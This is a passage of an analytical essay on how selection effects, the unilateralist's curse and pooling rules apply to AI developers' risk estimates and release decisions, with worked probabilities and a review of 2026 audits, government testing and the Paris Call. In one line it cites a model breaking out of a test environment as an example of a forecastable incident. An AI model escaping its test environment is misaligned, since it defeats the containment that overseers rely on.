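Agents should be more cautious when a mistaken launch is worse than a missed opportunity. If each of the 15 agents wanted to be 70 per cent sure that an initiative was good before launching it, a harmful one would go ahead only 12 per cent of the time, but the group would miss 67 per cent of the good ones. A developer worried about catastrophe might well accept that trade-off, though its rivals might not.

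The model comes from research on juries. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied trials in which conviction requires a unanimous vote. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others have voted to convict, which is evidence of guilt, so a juror with doubts may vote to convict anyway. They found that requiring unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people. An initiative that any agent can start has the same structure, because stopping it requires every agent to hold back.

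An individual agent also has little reason to keep to the 15 per cent rule. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proved that the best strategy for identical agents who cannot communicate is an equilibrium, so no single agent can improve the expected outcome by departing from it. But when the strategy involves acting at random, an agent can change its own probabilities without making the expected outcome worse.

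In the example, suppose one agent always acts on a favourable signal while the other 14 still do so only 15 per cent of the time. The chance that a harmful initiative goes ahead rises from 43 to 55 per cent, and the chance of missing a good one falls from 18 to 5 per cent. If the two errors are equally bad, these changes cancel out. The agent has no reason to think it has done harm, but if several others do the same, the expected outcome gets worse.

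### What a developer would need to know

The correction depends on facts that developers can only guess. Developer A's estimate rises from 8 to 19.5 per cent if there are five developers and their errors are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Under different assumptions, the same initial estimate leads to quite different corrected ones.

| Assumption | A's estimate after shrinkage | A's estimate if it is also the lowest |
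| --- | --- | --- |
| Two developers | 14% | 16% |
| Five developers | 14% | 19.5% |
| Ten developers | 14% | 22% |
| Five developers, errors half as large | 10% | 14% |
| Five developers, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 14% | 18% |

The number of developers is uncertain because some contenders never started a company. The size of the errors is even harder to estimate, because a developer that underestimates the risk may also underestimate how large its own error could be. If A thinks everyone's errors are half their true size, its corrected estimate is 14 per cent when it should be 19.5 per cent.

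Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real agents have different priors and overlapping information, and don't know exactly how many other agents there are. Including all of this makes a model far more complex. They doubt that people could usually do the calculation, partly because the value of a real initiative is seldom a single number.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* is more optimistic. It argues that the main result holds even if agents don't have identical priors, and that some people and firms already behave roughly as the theory recommends. As evidence it cites the offshore oil auctions and a jury experiment from 2000, in which individuals voted strategically under a unanimity rule, as the theory predicts, though the theory predicted the group's verdicts less well. Neither example is very reassuring about AI, because a developer can't improve its judgment through repeated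 experience of catastrophes.

A rough correction is still better than none. A doesn't have to calculate 19.5 per cent to see that 8 per cent is too low. The estimate in every row of the table is well above 8 per cent, and in this example any of them would stop A from releasing a system that is worthwhile only if the risk is below 10 per cent.

The models also assume that all the agents want the same thing. If developers differ in risk tolerance or in access to money and chips, A cannot infer their estimates from their positions in the race.

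### When only some developers correct

A developer that corrects its estimate of catastrophe risk while its rivals don't is still exposed to any catastrophe they cause. Its correction may also barely change the error in the estimate of whichever developer leads.

Suppose ten developers estimate the risk, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of σ. If none of them corrects for selection and the developer with the lowest estimate leads, the leader's estimate is 1.54σ too low on average. Suppose instead that five of them, chosen at random, do correct. Those five raise their estimates, invest less and fall behind, so the leader comes from the other five. The lowest estimate among the other five is still 1.16σ too low on average, which means that correction by half the developers removes only about a quarter of the leader's error.

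Even this is too favourable, because the developers who correct are unlikely to be a random half. Those most open to the argument may be the ones who already thought the risk was high. If the five developers with the highest estimates correct, the leader is the same as before, and its estimate is still 1.54σ too low.

Release decisions show the same pattern. With ten developers and an initiative worth −1, the chance that someone goes ahead is 82 per cent if nobody corrects their estimate and 6 per cent if everyone uses the best threshold. If five chosen at random use it and the other five follow their own estimates, the chance is about 59 per cent.

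Meanwhile, the five careful developers have given up some money, researchers and influence over industry standards. If those able to act decide by vote, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest, a careful developer that has dropped out of the race could lose its vote just when the leaders need someone to disagree with them.

A developer could correct only some of its decisions. It might invest as if its original estimate were right, to stay in contention, but use the corrected estimate when deciding whether a system is safe enough to release. This keeps its influence and removes one source of dangerous releases. But the extra investment puts pressure on everyone else, and a developer that is cautious about releases loses revenue to less careful rivals.

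### The case for staying at the frontier

Many people who worry about AI argue that if a careful developer's withdrawal barely changes the leader's error, the developer does more good by staying at the frontier. Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls his version of this a "Race to the Top". According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he means that Anthropic shows by example that responsible practices are possible and uses "market-like forces" to spread them.

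Amodei gives recruitment as an example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is some evidence for the strategy, although it comes from the person with the most reason to believe in it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

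The strategy also has a drawback that a frontier developer may easily overlook. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better practices. If even the best current practices are badly inadequate, as he thinks, the improvement in practices doesn't make up for the race to superintelligence. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can spread good practices from second place. The argument for the strategy may therefore justify staying close to the leader but not trying to lead.

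How much caution a developer can exercise and still stay in the race is also disputed. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He reasoned that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is less impressed, but accepts that the forecast of a two- to three-day effect is slightly too low.

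Lifland expects more from Anthropic's other experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. If kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Both gains are modest, and the larger depends on a rule that Amodei wants the law to impose on every frontier company.

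The belief that one does more good by staying is also an estimate, and selection can favour it in the same way as a low risk estimate. People who think a careful company would only speed up the race don't start one, or they leave. Those who remain judged the benefits most favourably, and some of them will be wrong.

Suppose three equally well-informed people each consider whether starting a careful AI company would do more good than harm. Net good and net harm are equally likely beforehand, and each person's judgment is right three times in four. One concludes that the company would do net good and founds it. On its own, that judgment has a 75 per cent chance of being right. If the other two independently concluded that the company would do net harm, the chance falls to 25 per cent.

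Founders can partly check for this selection effect, because it is easier to find out who declined to join the race than to learn a rival's private estimate of the risk. They would have to find out why each person declined, since staying out for lack of money is no evidence against starting a company. They would also have to count people who never came close to founding one, who are harder to find.

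Part of the case for staying rests on a developer's belief that it is safer than its rivals, and a developer can do more on its own to correct that belief. Each developer has its own safety advantage to estimate, so shrinking the estimate toward the prior in the ordinary way is enough if the prior is right. In the earlier example, shrinkage would roughly halve the most confident developer's apparent advantage. If the smaller advantage no longer outweighs the pressure the developer adds to the race, it loses this reason for staying.

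Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But the people who decide whether that point has come are the ones who thought it was worth entering the race. Lifland would rather give governments the power to block dangerous training and releases than trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work, despite expecting many problems with government control. Even without such government power, a developer could write down in advance which findings would make it slow down or leave, and ask people who refused to join the race to judge whether the evidence supported those findings.

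## Pooling estimates and deferring to a group

A developer that corrects its risk estimate alone has to guess how many rivals it has and how large everyone's errors are. Developers that share their estimates can avoid some of this guesswork. In the opening example, the five developers' estimates ran from 8 to 32 per cent. If all five had acted on the average of 20 per cent, each would have spent $20 billion, and none would have led because of its optimism.

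### Six rules for five developers

A *pooling rule* is a fixed way to combine several estimates or votes into one estimate or decision. To compare some of these rules, suppose five developers judge whether an initiative would do more good than harm. As in the unilateralist's curse, each developer's estimate is the initiative's true value *V* plus an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution.

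| Rule | Harmful initiative (*V* = −1) goes ahead | Good initiative (*V* = +1) missed | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one may act | 58% | 0.01% | 53% |
| One developer, picked by lot, decides | 16% | 16% | 71% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 88% |
| Average estimate above zero | 1% | 1% | 91% |
| Four of the five must approve | 0.3% | 18% | 80% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 58% | 53% |

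In the last column, the values of initiatives also follow a standard normal distribution. Each percentage compares a rule's expected result with that of a group that always knew the true value. Five developers do worse than one of them picked at random, whether each can act alone or each has a veto.

Majority voting does well because it fails only if at least three of the five developers make a mistake that each makes just 16 per cent of the time. Averaging does slightly better because it also uses the size of each developer's estimate. The average of five independent errors has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, compared with 1 for a single error, so an average error above 1 is rare.

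So far both mistakes have counted equally. Suppose instead that one is worse than the other, and that good and harmful initiatives are equally common. Requiring four approvals instead of three changes the outcome only when exactly three developers approve, which is 5.3 times as likely for a good initiative as for a harmful one. The stricter rule is therefore better only if a harmful release is more than 5.3 times as bad as a missed opportunity. The same reasoning gives the best number of approvals when the two mistakes are weighted differently.

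| Relative cost of the two mistakes | Approvals needed |
| --- | --- |
| Missing a good initiative is over 149 times worse | 1 |
| Missing a good initiative is 5.3 to 149 times worse | 2 |
| Neither is more than 5.3 times worse | 3 |
| A harmful release is 5.3 to 149 times worse | 4 |
| A harmful release is over 149 times worse | 5 |

A catastrophe could easily be more than 149 times as bad as going without a useful product, which would justify giving every developer a veto. But developers can do better by sharing their actual estimates. If a harmful release is 1,000 times as bad as missing a good one, they should go ahead only when their average estimate is above 0.69. Harmful releases then go ahead 0.008 per cent of the time, slightly less often than when every developer has a veto, and the group misses 24 per cent of good releases instead of 58 per cent.

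### Which average to use

Developers who pool risk estimates also have to choose which average to use. Suppose five of them put the risk at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. The ordinary average is 17 per cent, and the *median*, or middle estimate, is 10 per cent. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 9.8 per cent.

The ordinary average is the highest because the 50 per cent estimate adds more to it than the other four combined. If errors are symmetrical in log-odds, as in the earlier model of the leader's error, the ordinary average tends to be too high, while the average of the log-odds has no systematic error.

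Even a well-chosen average can stay too close to the prior. Suppose A and D, the developers with estimates of 8 and 25 per cent, share a prior with a mean of 20 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points, and their errors are independent with the same standard deviation. Each shrinks its estimate halfway to 20, which gives 14 and 22.5 per cent, with an average of 18.3. Someone with the same prior who saw both original estimates would put the risk at 17.7 per cent, the average of 8, 25 and 20. Averaging the shrunken estimates gives the prior too much weight because each developer has already included it.

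Forecasters sometimes correct for this by *extremizing*, which means multiplying the average log-odds by a number greater than 1. This moves the forecast away from 50 per cent, which can be a serious mistake when the event is unlikely. If five developers all put the risk at 10 per cent, doubling the log-odds gives 1.2 per cent. But if they all began at 2 per cent and rose to 10 after seeing different evidence, their combined evidence supports an estimate above 10 per cent. Doubling the movement from 2 per cent, measured in log-odds, gives 38 per cent.

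The right multiple depends on how much their evidence overlaps. If all five had seen the same evidence, the answer would still be 10 per cent. A group that does not know where its members' estimates came from should probably not extremize.

### Condorcet's and Aumann's theorems

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. In his *jury theorem*, an odd number of voters choose between two options, and each is right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. When each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time in a group of five, 85 per cent in a group of 25, and 98 per cent in a group of 101.

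If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and a majority of 101 voters is right just 2 per cent of the time. The theorem also assumes that people vote for the option they believe is right, but jurors may have reason to vote otherwise under a unanimity rule.

In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of Condorcet's theorem. A larger group has a more accurate average estimate, but its highest estimate is further from the truth. Adding developers therefore helps if the group acts on its average estimate, but does harm if the most optimistic developer can act alone.

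The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if rational people have the same prior, and their current estimates are *common knowledge*, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the estimates, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

A and D could reach agreement by talking. A announces its shrunken estimate of 14 per cent. D knows how A shrinks its estimates, so D can work out that A started with 8, combine that with its own 25, and announce 17.7. A can then work out that D started with 25 and reach 17.7 as well.

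This fails if their priors differ. If A's prior had a mean of 10 per cent and D's a mean of 30 per cent, they would end up at 14.3 and 21 per cent even after sharing everything they knew. Bostrom and colleagues single out the assumption of identical priors as problematic, and observe that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing and a joint discussion. Sharing evidence can also be dangerous, because a developer might be unable to explain why it is worried about its system without telling rivals how to build a dangerous capability.

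### Shared errors and missing members

Agreement does not make a group right. If the errors of any two developers have a correlation of *c*, the variance of the average error is

σ²[*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*]

The second term shrinks as more developers join, but the first does not. With five developers and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, a harmful initiative of value −1 goes ahead about 10 per cent of the time under the averaging rule, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. Even an unlimited number of developers could not get this below 8 per cent, because their average would be no more accurate than that of two independent developers. Pooling averages out the errors that differ between developers, which are the ones selection acts on, but leaves the shared error unchanged.

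A large enough shared error makes pooling harmful. Suppose a common mistake leads all five developers to overestimate an initiative by 1.5, so that a true value of −1 looks like +0.5 before their individual errors are added. Each developer would wrongly approve it 69 per cent of the time. A majority would do so 83 per cent of the time, and their average estimate would be above zero 87 per cent of the time.

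Developers can also create shared errors by copying one another. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) models how beliefs spread among scientists. It describes how copying can be sensible, since other people may know something you don't, but finds that it is sometimes bad for scientific belief.

This can happen, for example, when agents vote publicly. Suppose the earlier group of 15 agents, each with a signal that is right 75 per cent of the time, announce their votes in turn. If the first two agree, the third should side with them regardless of its own signal, and so should everyone after it. The group is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent in a secret ballot. Developers should therefore submit their estimates before they see anyone else's.

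Leaving out the pessimists is at least as damaging. In the earlier example, only the five most optimistic of ten companies built a system whose release had a value of −1. A majority of all ten would approve the release 0.2 per cent of the time, but a majority of the five builders would approve it 20 per cent of the time, because only three of the original ten need to be mistaken. With a true risk of 20 per cent and errors of 10 points, the builders' average risk estimate would be about 12.6 per cent.

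Bostrom and colleagues accept that a vote limited to those able to act could be skewed in this way, and consider including everyone competent to judge the initiative. But they also see reason to exclude some of those who can act, such as a country that votes on a geoengineering project while intending to go ahead whatever the result. If one of five developers did this, the chance of a harmful release would rise from 3 to 17 per cent. If the most optimistic developer always ignored the vote, the chance would be 58 per cent, the same as with no vote.

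### False reports

Developers that know how a group will use their estimates may not report them honestly. A developer that wants to release its system could understate the risk, and one that wants to slow its rivals could overstate it. The table shows how much a single false report changes each kind of average.

| Reported risks | Ordinary average | Median | Average of log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
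| 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% (all honest) | 17.2% | 10% | 9.8% |
| The lowest estimator reports 0.01% | 17.0% | 10% | 4.1% |
| The highest estimator reports 99% | 27.0% | 10% | 21.3% |

The ordinary average is easy to push up but hard to push down, because no report can be below zero. The average of log-odds is easy to move in both directions, and a single report of exactly zero would make the pooled estimate zero. The median does not move in either case, because it depends only on which estimate is in the middle.

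If a developer wants the group's figure as close as possible to its own estimate, the median also gives it no reason to lie. The developer at 1 per cent would like a figure below 10, but any report below 10 leaves the median unchanged, and a report above 10 raises it. The median can still fail if developers collude, since three of the five could set it wherever they liked. It is also slightly less accurate when everyone is honest. A majority vote effectively uses the median, which is why its error rate in the first table is 3 per cent rather than 1.

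Another way to encourage honesty is to reward accurate forecasts. The *Brier score* gives a forecaster who reports a probability *q* for an event a penalty of *q*² if the event does not happen and (1 − *q*)² if it does. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. After a catastrophe, though, there may be nobody left to impose the penalty. If forecasters expect it to apply only when no catastrophe happens, their best report is zero, whatever they believe.

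Scoring forecasts of rare events also takes a very long time to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose one developer puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 10 per cent. The evidence would favour the first by 20 to 1 only after 32 years without a catastrophe. If the second were right, the chance of getting through those years without one would be about 3 per cent.

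An organiser could instead score forecasts of smaller events, such as whether a model will break out of a test environment in the next six months. This would expose general overconfidence, but a developer might predict small accidents well and still be wrong about large ones. Scoring developers on how well they predict one another's answers would give results sooner, but it would also reward errors they share.

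### The principle of conformity

A developer can defer to a group without changing its mind. Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* for people who act for the common good when any one of them could start or block an initiative. Each should become less likely to act alone, to the point where the group would no longer be expected to start or block too many initiatives. One way to follow the principle is to raise one's own threshold for acting, without consulting anyone. Another is to let the group decide, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

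In Bostrom and colleagues' oddest example, the tallest agent decides and everyone else complies. The rule helps because height is unrelated to anyone's estimate of the initiative. The tallest of five developers is no more optimistic than the others on average, so a harmful initiative of value −1 goes ahead 16 per cent of the time instead of 58 per cent. The rule doesn't correct the tallest agent's own errors, and Bostrom and colleagues think it very unlikely that people would accept it.

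Letting the leading developer decide could increase the risk, because the leader may owe its position to its optimism. If optimism had no effect on who led, the chance of a harmful release would again be 16 per cent. With a correlation of 0.3 between optimism and the leadership score, it would be about 25 per cent. If the most optimistic developer always led, it would be 58 per cent.

Under more practical versions, people defer to existing laws and customs or hold a majority vote. In 1974, for example, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They did so until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced broad agreement on how the work should proceed. This shows that researchers can wait for a collective decision on a new technology, although they faced far less commercial pressure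 than AI developers do.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents who cannot hold a vote imagine one and act only if a majority would approve. This helps only if the most optimistic agents realise that they are unusually optimistic. A developer that knows nothing about its rivals' views will expect them to resemble its own, so whenever it favours acting, it will imagine that a majority approves.

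Bostrom and colleagues also note, as an objection to their own principle, that mavericks and dissidents drove much of what people now regard as progress. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US position in Vietnam was, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. One reply is that people may be more likely to remember unilateral actions that turned out well than those that turned out badly. Another is that a wider electorate, including people outside the government, might have supported the leak.

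Their best reply is that earlier societies may have been far too deferential for other reasons, so a bias towards acting alone brought them closer to the right amount of independence. The principle would then have done harm in the past but could do good in a field that already rewards people for being first. The principle also requires people to conform only in how they act, not in what they believe. Armstrong points out that courts, politics, markets and universities are adversarial systems that make use of people's biases and errors, and a group whose members all deferred in their beliefs would have no independent estimates to pool.

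The table of relative costs suggests that mavericks should be free to act alone when a failed idea does little harm and a successful one does hundreds of times as much good. This describes much of science and business, but not releasing a system that might cause a catastrophe. Some cases are hard to classify. Bostrom and colleagues' 2013 paper describes how the staff of the *Progressive* magazine, believing that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. The paper concludes that it may be too soon to say whether they were wrong.

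Giving each member a veto creates the opposite curse, in which one member's mistaken objection can stop a good initiative. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, and he stays there because one giantess refuses. Vetoes could block better medicines or defences against cyberattacks. A veto that only delayed a release would do much less harm, because the group could reconsider with better evidence, whereas it could not undo the release of model weights that other people had already downloaded.

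### Joint bids for oil leases

Oil companies can pool their estimates directly by bidding together. In *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* (2003), Hendricks, Porter and Tan studied joint bidding in US federal auctions of offshore oil and gas leases. They extended the theory of legal cartels, groups of bidders who are allowed to cooperate, to prizes with a common value. Bidders can always collude efficiently when each one's value is purely its own, but they may not be able to when the value is common, because fear of the winner's curse can stop companies from bidding at all.

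A company with a high estimate may also be better off if nobody colludes. The actual bids fitted a common-value model, in which worry about overpaying can keep companies from bidding jointly on tracts that are barely worth bidding for. Pooling can therefore fail even when it is legal and the companies have money at stake.

AI developers might run into a similar problem. The developer with the lowest risk estimate has the most to lose from a pool, since it expects to lead without one and thinks the others are exaggerating the danger. If it stays out, the pool is missing the member whose error matters most. The comparison is imperfect because a bidding ring also lets companies avoid competing on price, so information is not their only reason for joining or refusing.

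### Auditors, government tests and shared alerts in 2026

Several arrangements from 2026 subject developers to outside judgment, though none pools estimates of catastrophe risk. On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's new name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and oversight by an independent committee of its board.

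In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January. But the pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January.

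These auditors will judge whether a company's controls work, which is different from judging how likely its systems are to cause a catastrophe. A developer could have controls that work as intended and still greatly underestimate the risk.

According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires of auditors or how to handle their conflicts of interest. The criticism is sound, although Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules.

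A developer that can choose its auditor can recreate the selection effect. Suppose five honest auditors assess a system whose release has a value of −1, each with an error drawn from a standard normal distribution. An auditor picked at random would approve the release 16 per cent of the time. If the developer can identify and hire the most lenient of the five, it gets approval 58 per cent of the time. This is the same probability as if any one of the auditors could have released the system.

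If each of five developers had its own five auditors to choose from and relied on the most lenient, there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one developer got approval. This can happen without bad faith, because a developer that sincerely thinks the risk is small will find a lenient auditor's methods more reasonable than a strict one's, and the lenient auditor will win more business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that auditors who do the work properly need protection from being undercut by those who don't.

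Assigning auditors by lot would bring the chance of approval for a single harmful release back to 16 per cent, for the same reason that the tallest-decides rule works. Requiring a majority of five auditors would reduce it to 3 per cent if their errors were independent. They may not be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluation methods are developing more slowly than the systems they are meant to test, and auditors who use the same outdated test will miss the same danger.

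OpenAI, one of the accord's signatories, has chosen credible assessors without being forced to. It signed agreements with four of them on 16 November and counts this towards its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of all four choices but says the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

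Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that access matters. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, so a test of the finished model or a group decision about releasing it can come too late. Apollo is one of OpenAI's four assessors and has an interest in getting more access, but its point about timing applies to any auditor.

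Governments have also gained some access to models before release. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August, the White House and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia discussed a broader framework for reviewing frontier models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details.

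A government tester has an advantage over an auditor that the developer hires, because the developer did not choose the tester for its optimism. If the same tester judged every release and could block any of them, the arrangement would be close to the rule in which one developer picked by lot decides for the group. The tester's mistakes would affect every company, but adding developers would not multiply the chances of a mistake as it does when each developer decides alone.

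The framework seems to meet only part of this condition. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes it as voluntary, and a developer that strongly disagrees with the testers is most likely to opt out. The framework's secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the tests are strict or whether every company faces the same ones.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed in November, comes closest to sharing evidence. Its text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Participants in talks in Paris had backed independent public assessments of advanced models and faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, according to the French president in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI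 Safety Priorities*.

Alerts could correct a mistake that all developers share, which averaging their estimates cannot do. If they all wrongly believe that a safeguard works, pooling their estimates will only confirm the belief, but a report that the safeguard failed at one company gives all of them a reason to change their minds. However, a developer that thinks the risk is small will probably classify fewer incidents as serious, so the most optimistic companies may report the least. A shared definition of a serious incident would help, especially if someone outside the company applied it.

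Signatories to the Paris Call promise to share alerts, but it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google and Meta did not sign it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak. Companies that did not sign may still learn from any public alerts, but their own incidents could be missing from the evidence others rely on.

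### Agreement about the risk is not agreement about what to do

Pooling corrects errors in developers' risk estimates but does not remove differences in their risk tolerance or incentives. If five developers all accept that the risk is 20 per cent, four that would tolerate only 10 per cent will hold back, but a fifth that would tolerate 25 per cent will still release its system. A binding majority vote would stop the fifth developer by overruling its preference, not by correcting an error.

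A vote does not help if most of the voters have the same bad incentives. In the earlier example from Choi and colleagues' model, a release benefits society only if the risk is below 4.8 per cent. If five firms were each liable for a tenth of the harm, they would all vote for the release even if they all correctly put the risk at 10 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three agents able to start an initiative favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. They suggest it might be morally better to count those people's votes too. For AI, that would mean giving a say to people who would share the losses from a catastrophe but receive none of the developers' profits.
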